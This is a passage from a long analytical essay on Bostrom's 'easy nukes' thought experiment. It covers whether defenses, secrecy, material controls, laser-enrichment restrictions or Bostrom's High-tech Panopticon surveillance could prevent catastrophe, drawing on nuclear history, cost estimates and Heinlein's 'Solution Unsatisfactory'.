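In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he responded to a related worry by saying that attackers having the advantage in one area need not be a disaster, since defenders may have it elsewhere. Cannons defeated castles, for instance, but warfare as a whole did not clearly become easier for attackers. This argument works when the attacker has to succeed in several areas to win, as an invading army does. But a person with an easy nuke needs to succeed only once, and excellent defenses in other areas, such as computer security or clean air, would not save the city.

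Buterin's account of what happens when defense is hard is close to Bostrom's. He expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He therefore has good reasons to want defense to be easy, but it may still be hard. If easy nukes were possible, there would be very little defensive technology for his preferred approach to accelerate.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the EA Forum, makes a different criticism of defensive acceleration. It argues that technologies do not necessarily have a built-in balance between offense and defense, and that people worried about catastrophes should put more effort into political institutions that can investigate and stop threats. This seems right for easy nukes, where the same glass and battery could make a harmless lamp or a bomb, and where prevention would depend almost entirely on institutions.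 But the question remains of how much power those institutions would need.

### Does the argument need defense to be impossible?

Nobody knows of a defense that would work against easy nukes, but that does not prove that none is possible. Oppenheimer, writing about real nuclear weapons in 1953, did not believe that any defense would be a permanent solution, but he added that "we cannot today be certain" (quoted in *Candor about the Art of Defense I*). Bostrom's doubt about protective technology is just as tentative.

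There is no firm answer, because the thought experiment doesn't specify how the bomb works. Physicists can't work out whether a fictional reaction would give a detectable warning sign, or whether some device could prevent it throughout a city. Such a device is as easy to imagine as the bomb itself.

Most of the argument doesn't depend on whether a defense could eventually be developed. The lack of an affordable one soon after the secret gets out would be enough for easy nukes to devastate civilization. At a hundred attacks a year, the world might have only a few years before its economy failed. British gunners got better at shooting down V-1 flying bombs much faster than that in 1944, but engineers had already spent years developing their radars and shells. Enriched uranium is still hard to detect after more than seventy years of work, even though scientists know exactly what they are looking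 for.

Research would also be harder in a world of easy nukes, because many of the laboratories and factories would be in cities that people were bombing or fleeing. Even a successful device would protect civilization only after governments had installed it in thousands of cities.

Only Bostrom's claim that the world would become permanently vulnerable depends on the stronger claim that no defense will ever work. Whether a defense is eventually found affects how long any emergency measures would have to last. If engineers found a cheap way to prevent the explosions after thirty years, governments could in principle stop watching every home. Without one, they would have to keep watching for as long as people could make the bomb.

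## Could restricting knowledge and materials work?

A government that can't shield a city or find a hidden bomb can still try to stop people from making one by restricting access to the necessary knowledge, materials or equipment. Governments have restricted real nuclear weapons for eighty years with a good deal of success, but their methods depend on controlling fissile material, which Bostrom's bomb doesn't need.

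### The hard part of a real bomb

The Manhattan Project's spending shows what makes a real bomb hard to build. The table lists its main costs through 1945, in dollars of the time, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Part of the project | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63 per cent |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21 per cent |
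| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5 per cent |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4 per cent |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4 per cent |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2 per cent |

The Manhattan Project spent about 21 times as much on the two sites that made fissile material as it did on Los Alamos. Some of that money was spent because nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work best, so the project built two enormous plants at Oak Ridge for different methods, at about $500 million each. A country building a bomb later could avoid the failures, but it would still need an industrial plant that takes years to build and is hard to hide.

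In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory tested how much protection secrecy about bomb design gave. It asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published records of this Nth Country Experiment. The name refers to the question of which country would get the bomb next.

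Two physicists started, and a third joined before one of the original pair left. They had to avoid all classified material and could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. They finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built the bomb, but a veteran weapons designer, James Frank, told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

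Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. Those in the experiment were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and could use the laboratory's computers. Turning a design into a weapon also takes practical skills that people mostly learn from each other. Even so, working out the secret design took only a few people a few years. By the experiment's own figures, a plutonium industry for a small country would cost about $60 million (some $600 million today), plus $10 million a year, and would need several hundred staff.

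The same obstacle stopped Aum Shinrikyo. In 1993 the cult bought a sheep station in Western Australia and looked for uranium there. It had money and scientists, and it wanted to bring about the apocalypse, but it was still a very long way from being able to turn uranium ore into a bomb.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. The fissile material bottleneck can't be the only reason, because Germany, Japan and several other countries could have made the material and chose not to build weapons. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Governments have allies, trade and reputations to lose, so other governments can often talk them out of having nuclear weapons. Diplomats can't put the same pressure on thousands of unknown individuals, so the bottleneck matters much more for stopping them.

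### What the control plans controlled

The first serious plan for international control relied on the bottleneck. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international agency that would run the dangerous activities itself and leave the rest to nations and private companies. The agency would take over in stages, starting with raw materials, then industrial production, and finally explosives.

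The consultants at first thought the problem nearly hopeless, but they became fairly confident after several weeks of visiting plants and questioning geologists and engineers. They titled one chapter "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries". Physics set those boundaries, because every way of releasing nuclear energy that they could foresee started with uranium. An agency that controlled uranium would therefore control everything that followed from it.

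They were much less worried about knowledge. Negotiators would have to tell other governments some secrets to show that the plan could work. Acheson's committee estimated that these disclosures might cut up to a year from a well-equipped rival's five-year effort, but would save a slower rival almost no time.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected it and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

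The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is less ambitious and lets countries keep their own nuclear industries. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody has diverted nuclear material. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, install seals and cameras, and look for signs of undeclared work.

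Acheson's committee had seen little hope in an agency that merely policed national programmes, but the treaty has done better than this view suggested. Acton (2016), a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the wider system for managing civilian nuclear technology with military uses "remarkably successful to date", but thought it was under growing stress and that the prospects for strengthening it were bleak.

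If a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery, the agency proposed in 1946 would have had to run the world's glassworks, foundries and battery factories. Mining companies produce about 60,000 tonnes of uranium a year, from a few dozen mines. Factories produce more than a thousand times as much flat glass, and most of it ends up in buildings where the agency would have no staff. The agency could not separate safe activities from dangerous ones, because almost every activity uses the same materials as the bomb.

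The treaty's inspectors would be no better off. They can notice missing plutonium because only a few plants have any and each keeps careful records, but nobody keeps such records for glass. The inspectors also monitor governments, and in Bostrom's scenario a government could fully obey the treaty while its citizens destroyed cities.

### Can the law keep an idea secret?

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 already seems suited to restricting knowledge of easy nukes. Under the Act, all information on the design, development and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret, whoever thought of it, unless the government declassifies it. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment worked entirely from public sources, but their design became classified as soon as they wrote it down.

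The main test of the rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who had worked from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court to stop it, and in March the judge issued an injunction. He accepted that wrongly blocking the article would limit the freedom of the press, but reasoned that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation.

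The injunction held for about six months. During that time an investigator found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them after declassifying them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed the subject as a hobby, and the letter contained much of the same information. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule can bind people who have had no access to secrets.

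Morland wanted to show that secrecy gave a few experts too much power over nuclear policy. Bostrom notes that people might also publish a dangerous discovery so that more scientists can work on countermeasures. Neither motive is malicious. Morland's article did little harm because building a hydrogen bomb still requires fissile material, but if nukes were easy to make, a similar article would have given any reader instructions they could follow.

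Other laws have bigger gaps. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets American defense agencies refuse a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but it doesn't cover inventors who never apply for a patent. Several agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. The debate among scientists over whether to publish certain bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than publication alone would have.

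Bostrom points out that the public would never hear of a perfectly successful suppression, so the known cases are biased towards failure and secrecy may work more often than it seems to. Szilard's second attempt, in 1940, partly succeeded. The Manhattan Project also kept its work from the public until Hiroshima, although well over 100,000 people worked on it. This was possible because each worker needed to know only one small part, but an idea that fits in a sentence can't be divided that way.

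### The unilateralist's curse

With a secret like this, the least cautious person who knows it makes the decision for everyone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people share the same goal, each can act alone, and each may misjudge whether acting would do good. If n people know the secret, and each independently has probability r of deciding to publish, the chance that it survives follows the same rule as for any other leak:

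(1 − r)ⁿ

If five physicists know the secret and all want to protect the world, but each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publishing it would do more good than harm, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With 50 equally careful physicists, it falls to about half of one per cent.

One remedy is for people to defer to the group. If the five physicists agree to publish only when at least three of them are in favour, the chance of a mistaken publication falls from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent. American physicists did something similar in 1940, when they let a committee vet papers on fission. But this works only if the members know who else has the secret and all keep to the agreement. It would not bind outsiders, such as a student in another country who discovers the method.

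Threats of punishment could also lower r, but it would have to be very low. For the secret to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving among 1,000 people, each person's chance of ever publishing it must be below about one in 10,000. If a million science students could work out the method, the limit is about one in ten million. The formula assumes that people decide independently, so it overstates the risk where they copy each other's caution. It also leaves out theft, carelessness and spies, which increase the risk.

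### Taking away the glass

If a bomb needed glass, metal and electric current, governments could prevent people from building it by eliminating any one of the three. Bostrom rules out eliminating metal, since civilization can hardly exist without it. He thinks a government could ban glassmaking and confiscate windows, or seize batteries and magnets, but he expects that pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape and that some people would hide their batteries.

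Removing nearly all the glass from a city would still leave enough for thousands of bombs. A city of a million people might have 400,000 homes with ten panes each, or four million panes. If the police removed 99.9 per cent of them, 4,000 would be left, and the city would probably contain one or two people willing to use a bomb. By comparison, a loss of 0.1 per cent from a guarded store of fissile material might be too little for a single weapon.

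Confiscation would still help, because attackers would have to find a leftover pane and keep it hidden. In the formula for the share of humanity killed, confiscation lowers a, the share of willing attackers who can get what they need. If one person in a million were willing, there would be 8,200 willing attackers worldwide. If a fell to 1 per cent, only 82 of them could build a bomb. Even if all 82 succeeded, the deaths would be far below Bostrom's threshold, but the loss of 82 city centres would still be the worst disaster since the Second World War.

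So it matters how far a government can lower *a* when the ingredients are ordinary goods. The closest real evidence comes from rules on the ingredients of home-made explosives, some of which are also used in fertilizers or cleaning products.

The European Union tightened its rules in 2019, with effect from February 2021. Members of the public can't buy certain chemicals above set concentrations without a licence, and a country may refuse to issue licences at all. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases of a longer list of chemicals within 24 hours. Businesses and farmers can still buy what they need for their work.

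Earlier rules, in force since 2014, had mixed results. A 2017 European Commission review found that the restricted chemicals had become less available, partly because some shops had stopped stocking them, and that sellers were reporting more suspicious purchases. This suggests that the rules changed the market, but it doesn't show how many attacks they prevented. Terrorists still used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017.

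Bombers can also switch ingredients. Afghanistan banned a common fertilizer in 2010 because insurgents were using it in roadside bombs. The insurgents smuggled more in from Pakistan, and many later switched to a different chemical. In a 2018 study for the American government, the National Academies of Sciences recommended controlling several chemicals together because of this kind of substitution. It wanted the government to focus on retail sales, including online sales. It also compared several stricter systems, but asked for a more rigorous analysis of their costs and benefits before anyone chose between them.

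Researchers have better measurements of what happens when governments restrict the materials for illegal drugs. In 1995 the American authorities shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the price of the drug tripled, its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions fell by half. But the drug makers found other suppliers. The price was back to normal within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within eighteen.

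Drug makers have a steady income to protect, so they may try harder to get around a ban than a lone attacker would. An impulsive attacker might well give up if the chemicals were hard to buy. That is a good reason to restrict the ingredients of ordinary explosives, where each attack prevented saves lives and the deadliest home-made bombs have killed hundreds of people rather than a hundred thousand.

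These rules would work badly for easy nukes, though. A shopkeeper can notice a customer who wants an unusual amount of an unusual chemical, but someone buying one window pane and a battery wouldn't stand out. The European system also relies on keeping weaker products on sale, and there is no weaker version of glass to sell. Attackers might also find substitutes, since Bostrom doesn't say whether clear plastic would work as well as glass.

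### Slowing dangerous research

Restriction would be easier if it began before anyone had made the discovery. Bostrom prefers slowing selected lines of research, as part of the differential technological development he recommends, to stopping science in general. Stopping science would require ending invention almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

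Restricting knowledge and materials requires some warning of where the danger lies. If a government knew only that nuclear physics was dangerous, it would have to close the whole field and give up reactors and medical isotopes as well. Even if it knew exactly which experiment to forbid, it would have to tell its inspectors what to look for, which would begin to spread the secret.

Bostrom gives laser enrichment of uranium as an example of research to discourage. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and uranium bombs need, and enrichment raises that share. Commercial plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate isotopes of slightly different mass. Laser enrichment uses precisely tuned light to affect one isotope more than the other, and it might need less space, electricity and money than centrifuges.

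Bostrom argues that any technology that makes weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant weakens an important barrier to building a bomb, and that slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for it. He would like enrichment to become harder and more expensive.

### The plant in Kentucky

The industry is moving the other way, but slowly. *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (Snyder, 2016) described long-standing efforts to make the lasers commercially viable, with limited success. The leading process, SILEX, comes from Australia, and the American company Global Laser Enrichment has the exclusive licence to use it for uranium. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*, the company received a licence for a North Carolina plant in 2012 and gave it up in 2021 during a change of owners.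 It never built the plant, mainly because the nuclear fuel market was weak after the Fukushima accident.

The company completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and applied to build a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported on 1 December that the commission had approved the application after a 16-month review. The licence allows up to 6 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, a year. American reactors use about 13 million a year. The plant may enrich uranium to 8 per cent at most, far below weapons grade. Workers have begun to prepare the site, but the company has not yet made a final investment decision. It hopes to start commercial production by 2030.

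Opinions differ on how dangerous laser enrichment is. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, repeats a 2016 estimate that a plant smaller than a basketball court could make enough material for at least one weapon a year. Satellites would have trouble finding it. Many of the parts also have civilian uses, so a government could buy them without arousing much suspicion. NTI accepts that a secret programme would still be difficult and need rare expertise.

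The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* raised the possibility that SILEX works well for reactor fuel but is too cumbersome for making the highly enriched uranium used in weapons. The engineering details are secret, which helps contain the technology but makes it harder for outsiders to settle the question and judge the risk.

In 2010, the American Physical Society petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a proliferation assessment from every company that wants to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel. The commission refused in 2013, arguing in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) that companies lack the intelligence information for a meaningful assessment and that the State Department and other agencies are better placed to make one. Those agencies had already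 assessed SILEX in 1999, before the technology came to the United States. According to the society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition* (2013), nearly 2,400 people had written in support of the petition.

The regulator was probably right that a company should not judge its own risk, but an assessment from 1999 reveals little about a process that engineers have since spent decades improving. *SILEX*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls for a new public assessment. It favours governing the technology over halting it, with tighter export controls and IAEA methods designed for lasers, since the present methods suit centrifuges.

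The benefits of laser enrichment are also disputed. Slakey and Cohen argued that lower electricity bills would not outweigh the risk of proliferation, which is close to Bostrom's view. Wald, in *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?*, makes a stronger case for the technology. Lasers could recover useful uranium from hundreds of thousands of tons of leftover material, and Western countries want to replace Russia, which has about 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity. However, centrifuges could also replace Russian supply, and the American government is paying for new centrifuge projects too. Compared with building more centrifuges, the extra benefit of lasers looks fairly modest.

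Even a successful laser enrichment plant would not bring the world close to easy nukes. CSIS considers the barriers prohibitive for terrorist groups, which could not handle the uranium gas or run the lasers. The danger is that a few more states might get the bomb, or get it faster, which is reason enough for some caution.

### What a delay is worth

The usual reply to proposals like Bostrom's is that somebody else will do the research anyway. Other companies are working on laser enrichment, including one in South Africa. Bostrom answers that a scientist whose work doesn't change the date of a discovery is wasting time and money, and should stop for that reason alone. If the work does bring the discovery forward, stopping would delay it.

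A short delay can be valuable if a defense is on its way. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each month until the defense arrives two years later. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.98²⁴, or about 62 per cent. If researchers delay the danger by a year without delaying the defense, the chance rises to 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent.

The gain disappears if the same restrictions also delay the defense, as a ban on nuclear physics might. If no defense ever comes, a year's delay gives people only one more year of safety. That is still worthwhile, and Bostrom suggests that later societies may be better at handling such discoveries. With easy nukes, though, governments would need to know how to use the extra time. Szilard could perhaps have kept the secret for a few years in the 1930s, but nobody could have used those years to invent a way to live without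 windows or batteries.

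## Could policing everyone prevent the attacks?

If people keep their windows and batteries, a government has to stop them from turning these into bombs. Bostrom thinks only extremely thorough policing could do that, and such policing now looks roughly affordable. But it would have to work almost perfectly, in nearly every country, from its first year. The people running it might also be impossible to remove from power.

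### Why punishment is not enough

Police mostly act after a crime, but the prospect of prison deters some people from committing one, and it would deter some nuclear attackers too. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money, and a curious teenager might be afraid of getting caught. But Bostrom argues that deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker, because some members of the apocalyptic residual don't care what happens to them. Suppose ten people in every million would use a bomb if they expected to get away with it, and fear of punishment stops nine of them. The remaining one per million would still be 8,200 people worldwide.

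Attackers would also have a good chance of getting away with it. After a real nuclear explosion, investigators can study the radioactive debris for clues to where the fissile material came from. An easy nuke would be made from ordinary household goods, so its remains would probably be harder to trace. The blast would also destroy the nearest cameras and kill the nearest witnesses, and quite possibly the attacker.

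American senators worried about anonymous bombs as early as 1945. On 28 November that year, Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, asked him how the United States would know where to send its own bombs if hidden bombs had destroyed 40 American population centres. Groves found it hard to believe that an attacker wouldn't identify itself. McMahon asked whether he would launch the bombs at a country on suspicion alone. Groves said he wouldn't hesitate for long, because there would be no time for a jury trial. When McMahon objected that the country might be innocent, Groves compared its people to someone who dies when a driver swerves to avoid a child.

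Groves was thinking of attacks by other countries, which have cities of their own to lose. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter a lone attacker who wanted a city destroyed anyway. A government would have to find attackers before they finished their bombs.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes one way to do this, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Bostrom's version works like this:

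1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras facing in several directions. People may take it off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
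4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit.
5. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and programs watch the officers. Encrypting messages would not help a plotter, because the cameras would capture everything people typed and read. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

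He says the success of such policing would depend on how long the weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is, and how easily an observer can tell it from harmless activity. Easy nukes could be hard to police on all three counts. Repeated warnings are sensible when a crime takes a long time to prepare, but somebody who could assemble the weapon in ten minutes would finish before the police arrived. Officers would have to react to the first sign of trouble, when the preparation would be hardest to tell from something harmless, such as fixing a lamp.

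The tags could themselves supply bomb materials, because each would contain a battery, some metal and probably a glass lens. The government would be giving everyone the same materials it had spent years confiscating. Engineers might avoid this by using plastic lenses and sealed cases, unless the bomb could also be made with plastic.

### What would it cost?

Bostrom calculated that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Monitoring today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share is 0.9 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, it is 0.5 per cent. With the population and output of 2018, the share is 1.2 per cent at market rates and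 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity. If the $140 rises with American inflation to about $180, today's share at market rates is also 1.2 per cent. Bostrom's claim is close enough on all of these measures.

The $140, however, was the price at which everyone could afford the system, not an estimate of its cost, and most of the money might go on machine review. In 2025 the cheapest commercial AI models that accepted video cost about 10 cents per million tokens, the small units into which they divide their input. Each frame of video took roughly 250 tokens, so reviewing one frame per second all year would have cost about $800 per person. The full $140 would have paid for one frame every six seconds, with nothing left for tags, networks or officers. But a government buying in bulk would pay less, and a simple program in the tag could skip the hours when the wearer was asleep or nothing was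 changing.

Sending all the video to a data centre would be harder. Even at one megabit per second, 8.2 billion tags would produce several times as much traffic as the whole internet carries now, and about 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. The tags would have to review most of the footage themselves and upload only what looked suspicious.

The cost of the officers depends on how often the tags trigger a review. If each person's tag triggered one two-minute review a month, the world would need about 1.8 million full-time officers. With one review a day, it would need 55 million, and paying them $20,000 a year each would use up almost the entire budget.

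Bostrom thinks the system might even save money by preventing so much ordinary crime that countries could spend less on police, courts and prisons. That is possible if it works as intended. In 2019 he judged that it might soon be technically feasible and affordable, and the falling price of video analysis supports that view. But nobody has shown that software can recognize a rare and deliberately disguised crime among billions of people.

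In the 1940s, governments would have had to use people for surveillance instead. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 280,000 staff and informants in 1989 for a population of 16 million, and still did not watch most people most of the time. Matching that ratio worldwide in 1945 would have taken about 40 million people.

### How many attacks would it have to stop?

In 1945 the world had about 2.3 billion people. If one in a million were willing to attack and each tried once a year, there would be 2,300 attempts annually. If the world could tolerate one success a year, the police would have to stop the other 2,299, or 99.96 per cent.

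Even if policing let only one attack succeed a year on average, the chance of getting through a particular year without losing a city would be only about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would mean stopping 99.995 per cent of attempts. With today's population and 8,200 attempts, limiting successes to one would mean stopping 99.99 per cent.

A much less effective system could still keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold. If the police stopped 99 per cent of 8,200 attempts a year, 82 standard bombs would go off each year and kill about 8 million people, or 0.1 per cent of humanity. But the world economy probably could not survive losing 82 city centres a year for long.

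The task would also become easier with time, because people in prison can't try again. If willing attackers are a fixed share of the population, the police would catch nearly all the existing ones in the first year and afterwards deal mainly with those who had just grown up. With 2,300 willing attackers spread over fifty years of adult life, there would be about 46 new ones a year, and stopping all but one of them would require a 98 per cent success rate. The real number would be higher, because some older people would become willing later and others might copy a successful attack. But the work would be hardest at the start, when the officers had the least experience and the software had the most bugs.

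### How many innocent people would it catch?

If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people each year, that would be 8.2 million people in a world of 8.2 billion, or about 1,000 for each of the 8,200 real plotters. The table gives the figures for other false-alarm rates.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Total per year | Per real plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 82 million | 10,000 |
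| 0.1 per cent | 8.2 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 820,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 per cent | 82,000 | 10 |

Bostrom guesses that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. At exactly 1 per cent, 99 of every 100 prisoners would be innocent, which is nearly the same ratio.

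His guess is believable. A hundred innocent people per plotter would mean 820,000 prisoners, compared with about 11.5 million in the world's prisons today. If each plotter would otherwise have killed 100,000 people, this would save a thousand lives for every innocent prisoner. Even at 1,000 innocent people per plotter, it would save a hundred lives for each. But the prisoners would probably include a disproportionate number of physics students, people with mental illnesses and members of unpopular minorities, and voters who felt safe from arrest themselves might accept imprisoning far more innocent people than they should.

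Not everyone the software flagged would have to go to prison. If officers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people, only ten innocent people would remain for each plotter. But officers would also clear some plotters by mistake. If they cleared one plotter in fifty, the system could stop at most 98 per cent of attacks, however good the software was. Stricter officers would catch more plotters but also lock up more innocent people.

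Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the checking. A hundred random people would watch an anonymous clip, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten voted to investigate. If each viewer had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, about 3 per cent of innocent clips would reach the authorities. If each had a 30 per cent chance of recognizing a real bomb, almost all clips of real bombs would reach them. This works well when viewers make different mistakes, but it fails if the attacker disguises the bomb as something nearly everybody would consider harmless.

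Facial recognition gives some idea of what software can already do. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts, about one in 300,000. Even at that low rate, scanning everyone in the world once a day would produce about 26,000 false alerts daily. Matching a face to a photograph is also much easier than working out what somebody intends to do with a battery.

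A cheaper version of the Panopticon would tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Tagging 8.2 million people would cost about $1.1 billion a year. But the system would miss every attacker who had never seemed suspicious. At least 99.96 per cent of attackers would have to be on the list for the system to stop 99.96 per cent of attacks.

### Inspectors in every house

The idea that nuclear safety might require this much intrusion is as old as the bomb. At the 1945 hearing, Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked Groves whether the world could police a ban on military uses of atomic energy. Groves answered that inspectors would have to go everywhere, even "into every man's house", then corrected this to "not quite into every man's house". TIME printed the first phrase without the correction.

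The magazine's version was still close to Groves's view. Later in the same testimony, he said that nobody could depend on inspection without "every house subject to inspection without warning or without warrant". When McMahon asked about bombs that saboteurs had planted in cities, Groves said that complete protection would take inspectors in every room of everybody's house. Condon made much the same point a few months later when he warned, as Time reported, that such protection would require a police state.

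Groves was describing what reliable inspection would require, not recommending it. He said physicists had done much of the early work on blackboards, so inspectors would need to see those too, along with any notes scientists kept at home. Inspectors would also learn commercial secrets, such as the design of a new car brake, and he thought businesses could keep little private. He considered inspection useful but incomplete, and put more hope in open borders and free travel, which he thought would make it very hard for a dictator to prepare a war.

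The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who testified after Groves, was less worried about people's homes and believed that international inspection could work. Urey was closer to the truth about real nuclear weapons, because inspectors have been able to concentrate on mines, reactors and enrichment plants and have never needed to search homes. Groves would have been right if anyone could make a bomb from a window and a battery.

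### One country outside the system

If one person in a million is willing to attack, every million people outside the system add, on average, one unwatched attacker. If the world can tolerate only one successful attack a year, a single country the size of Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, would be enough to reach that limit by staying out. Attackers from elsewhere could also move there, build their bombs without interference and carry them across the border.

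Bostrom argues that if a biological weapon could kill billions of people after one release, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to refuse to monitor its citizens. He calls such a state "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it refuses because its constitution protects privacy and it is admirably governed in other ways. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. With easy nukes, a state that refused would be less dangerous, because each bomb destroys only one city and the neighbours could close their borders. But they would then have to search every traveller and truck for household goods that could be used to make a bomb.

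This is why Bostrom thinks policing would need strong global governance behind it. The other states would have to persuade or force the holdout to join. Groves doubted that the American public would support using force. He said inspection would work only if the United States were ready to attack any country that obstructed it. He couldn't imagine Americans starting a war because officials had kept an inspector out of a city, perhaps citing bad roads or a smallpox outbreak.

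Governments would be a danger too. Any of the world's almost 200 states could watch its citizens perfectly and still make as many easy nukes as it liked. Bostrom observes that stronger control at home may even have made past wars worse by helping states tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A global authority would therefore have to inspect governments as well as citizens.

Past attempts at cooperation are not very encouraging. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. He also mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But that required new chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans, a much smaller demand than making everyone wear a camera around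 their neck.

Countries may not need to agree on the system if one of them is strong enough to impose it on the rest. Bostrom accepts that imposing it would be enough to protect civilization, whether or not doing so was legitimate. Rival blocs could also each enforce it in their own territory, as they might have done after 1945, but each would have to trust the others not to let bombs through.

### The Peace Patrol

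Robert Heinlein imagined a single country policing the world in his short story *Solution Unsatisfactory* (1941), written before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. The weapon in the story is a radioactive dust that aircraft drop on cities, and nobody has a defense against it. The United States has used it to destroy Berlin, and other countries could have their own supply within about three months. Colonel Manning, who ran the weapon project, expects a series of dust wars that will last until about three quarters of humanity is dead and the survivors live in peasant villages. This outcome is very similar to Bostrom's pessimistic ending.

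Manning proposes to ground every aircraft in the world except those of the American military. A cabinet member accuses him of proposing a worldwide military dictatorship, and Manning agrees. His colleague would rather hand the dust to a democratic world government, but Manning thinks most of the world's voters have no experience of democracy. The president sides with Manning and orders all countries to disarm. A rival power pretends to comply and then attacks with its own dust, killing more than 800,000 people in Manhattan alone, and the United States narrowly wins.

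Manning then sets up an international Peace Patrol. Its commissioners serve for life and swear to protect the peace of the world, and its pilots are meant to guard countries other than their own. The narrator thinks this might have worked with twenty years of uninterrupted training, but the patrol gets about six. The president dies in a plane crash, and his successor, whose allies want to use the patrol to recover property abroad, tries to dismiss Manning. Manning tells him to look out of the window at six bombers, none with an American-born pilot. Manning becomes dictator of the world, though he never wanted the job.

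Heinlein's police have a much simpler task than police would face in a world of easy nukes, yet they still end up with power that nobody can check. The dust is an inefficient weapon without aircraft, and the police have a detector that finds uranium, so they can control airfields and mines and leave people's homes alone.

### What if the wrong people run it?

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might become cautious and conventional. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better way was possible.

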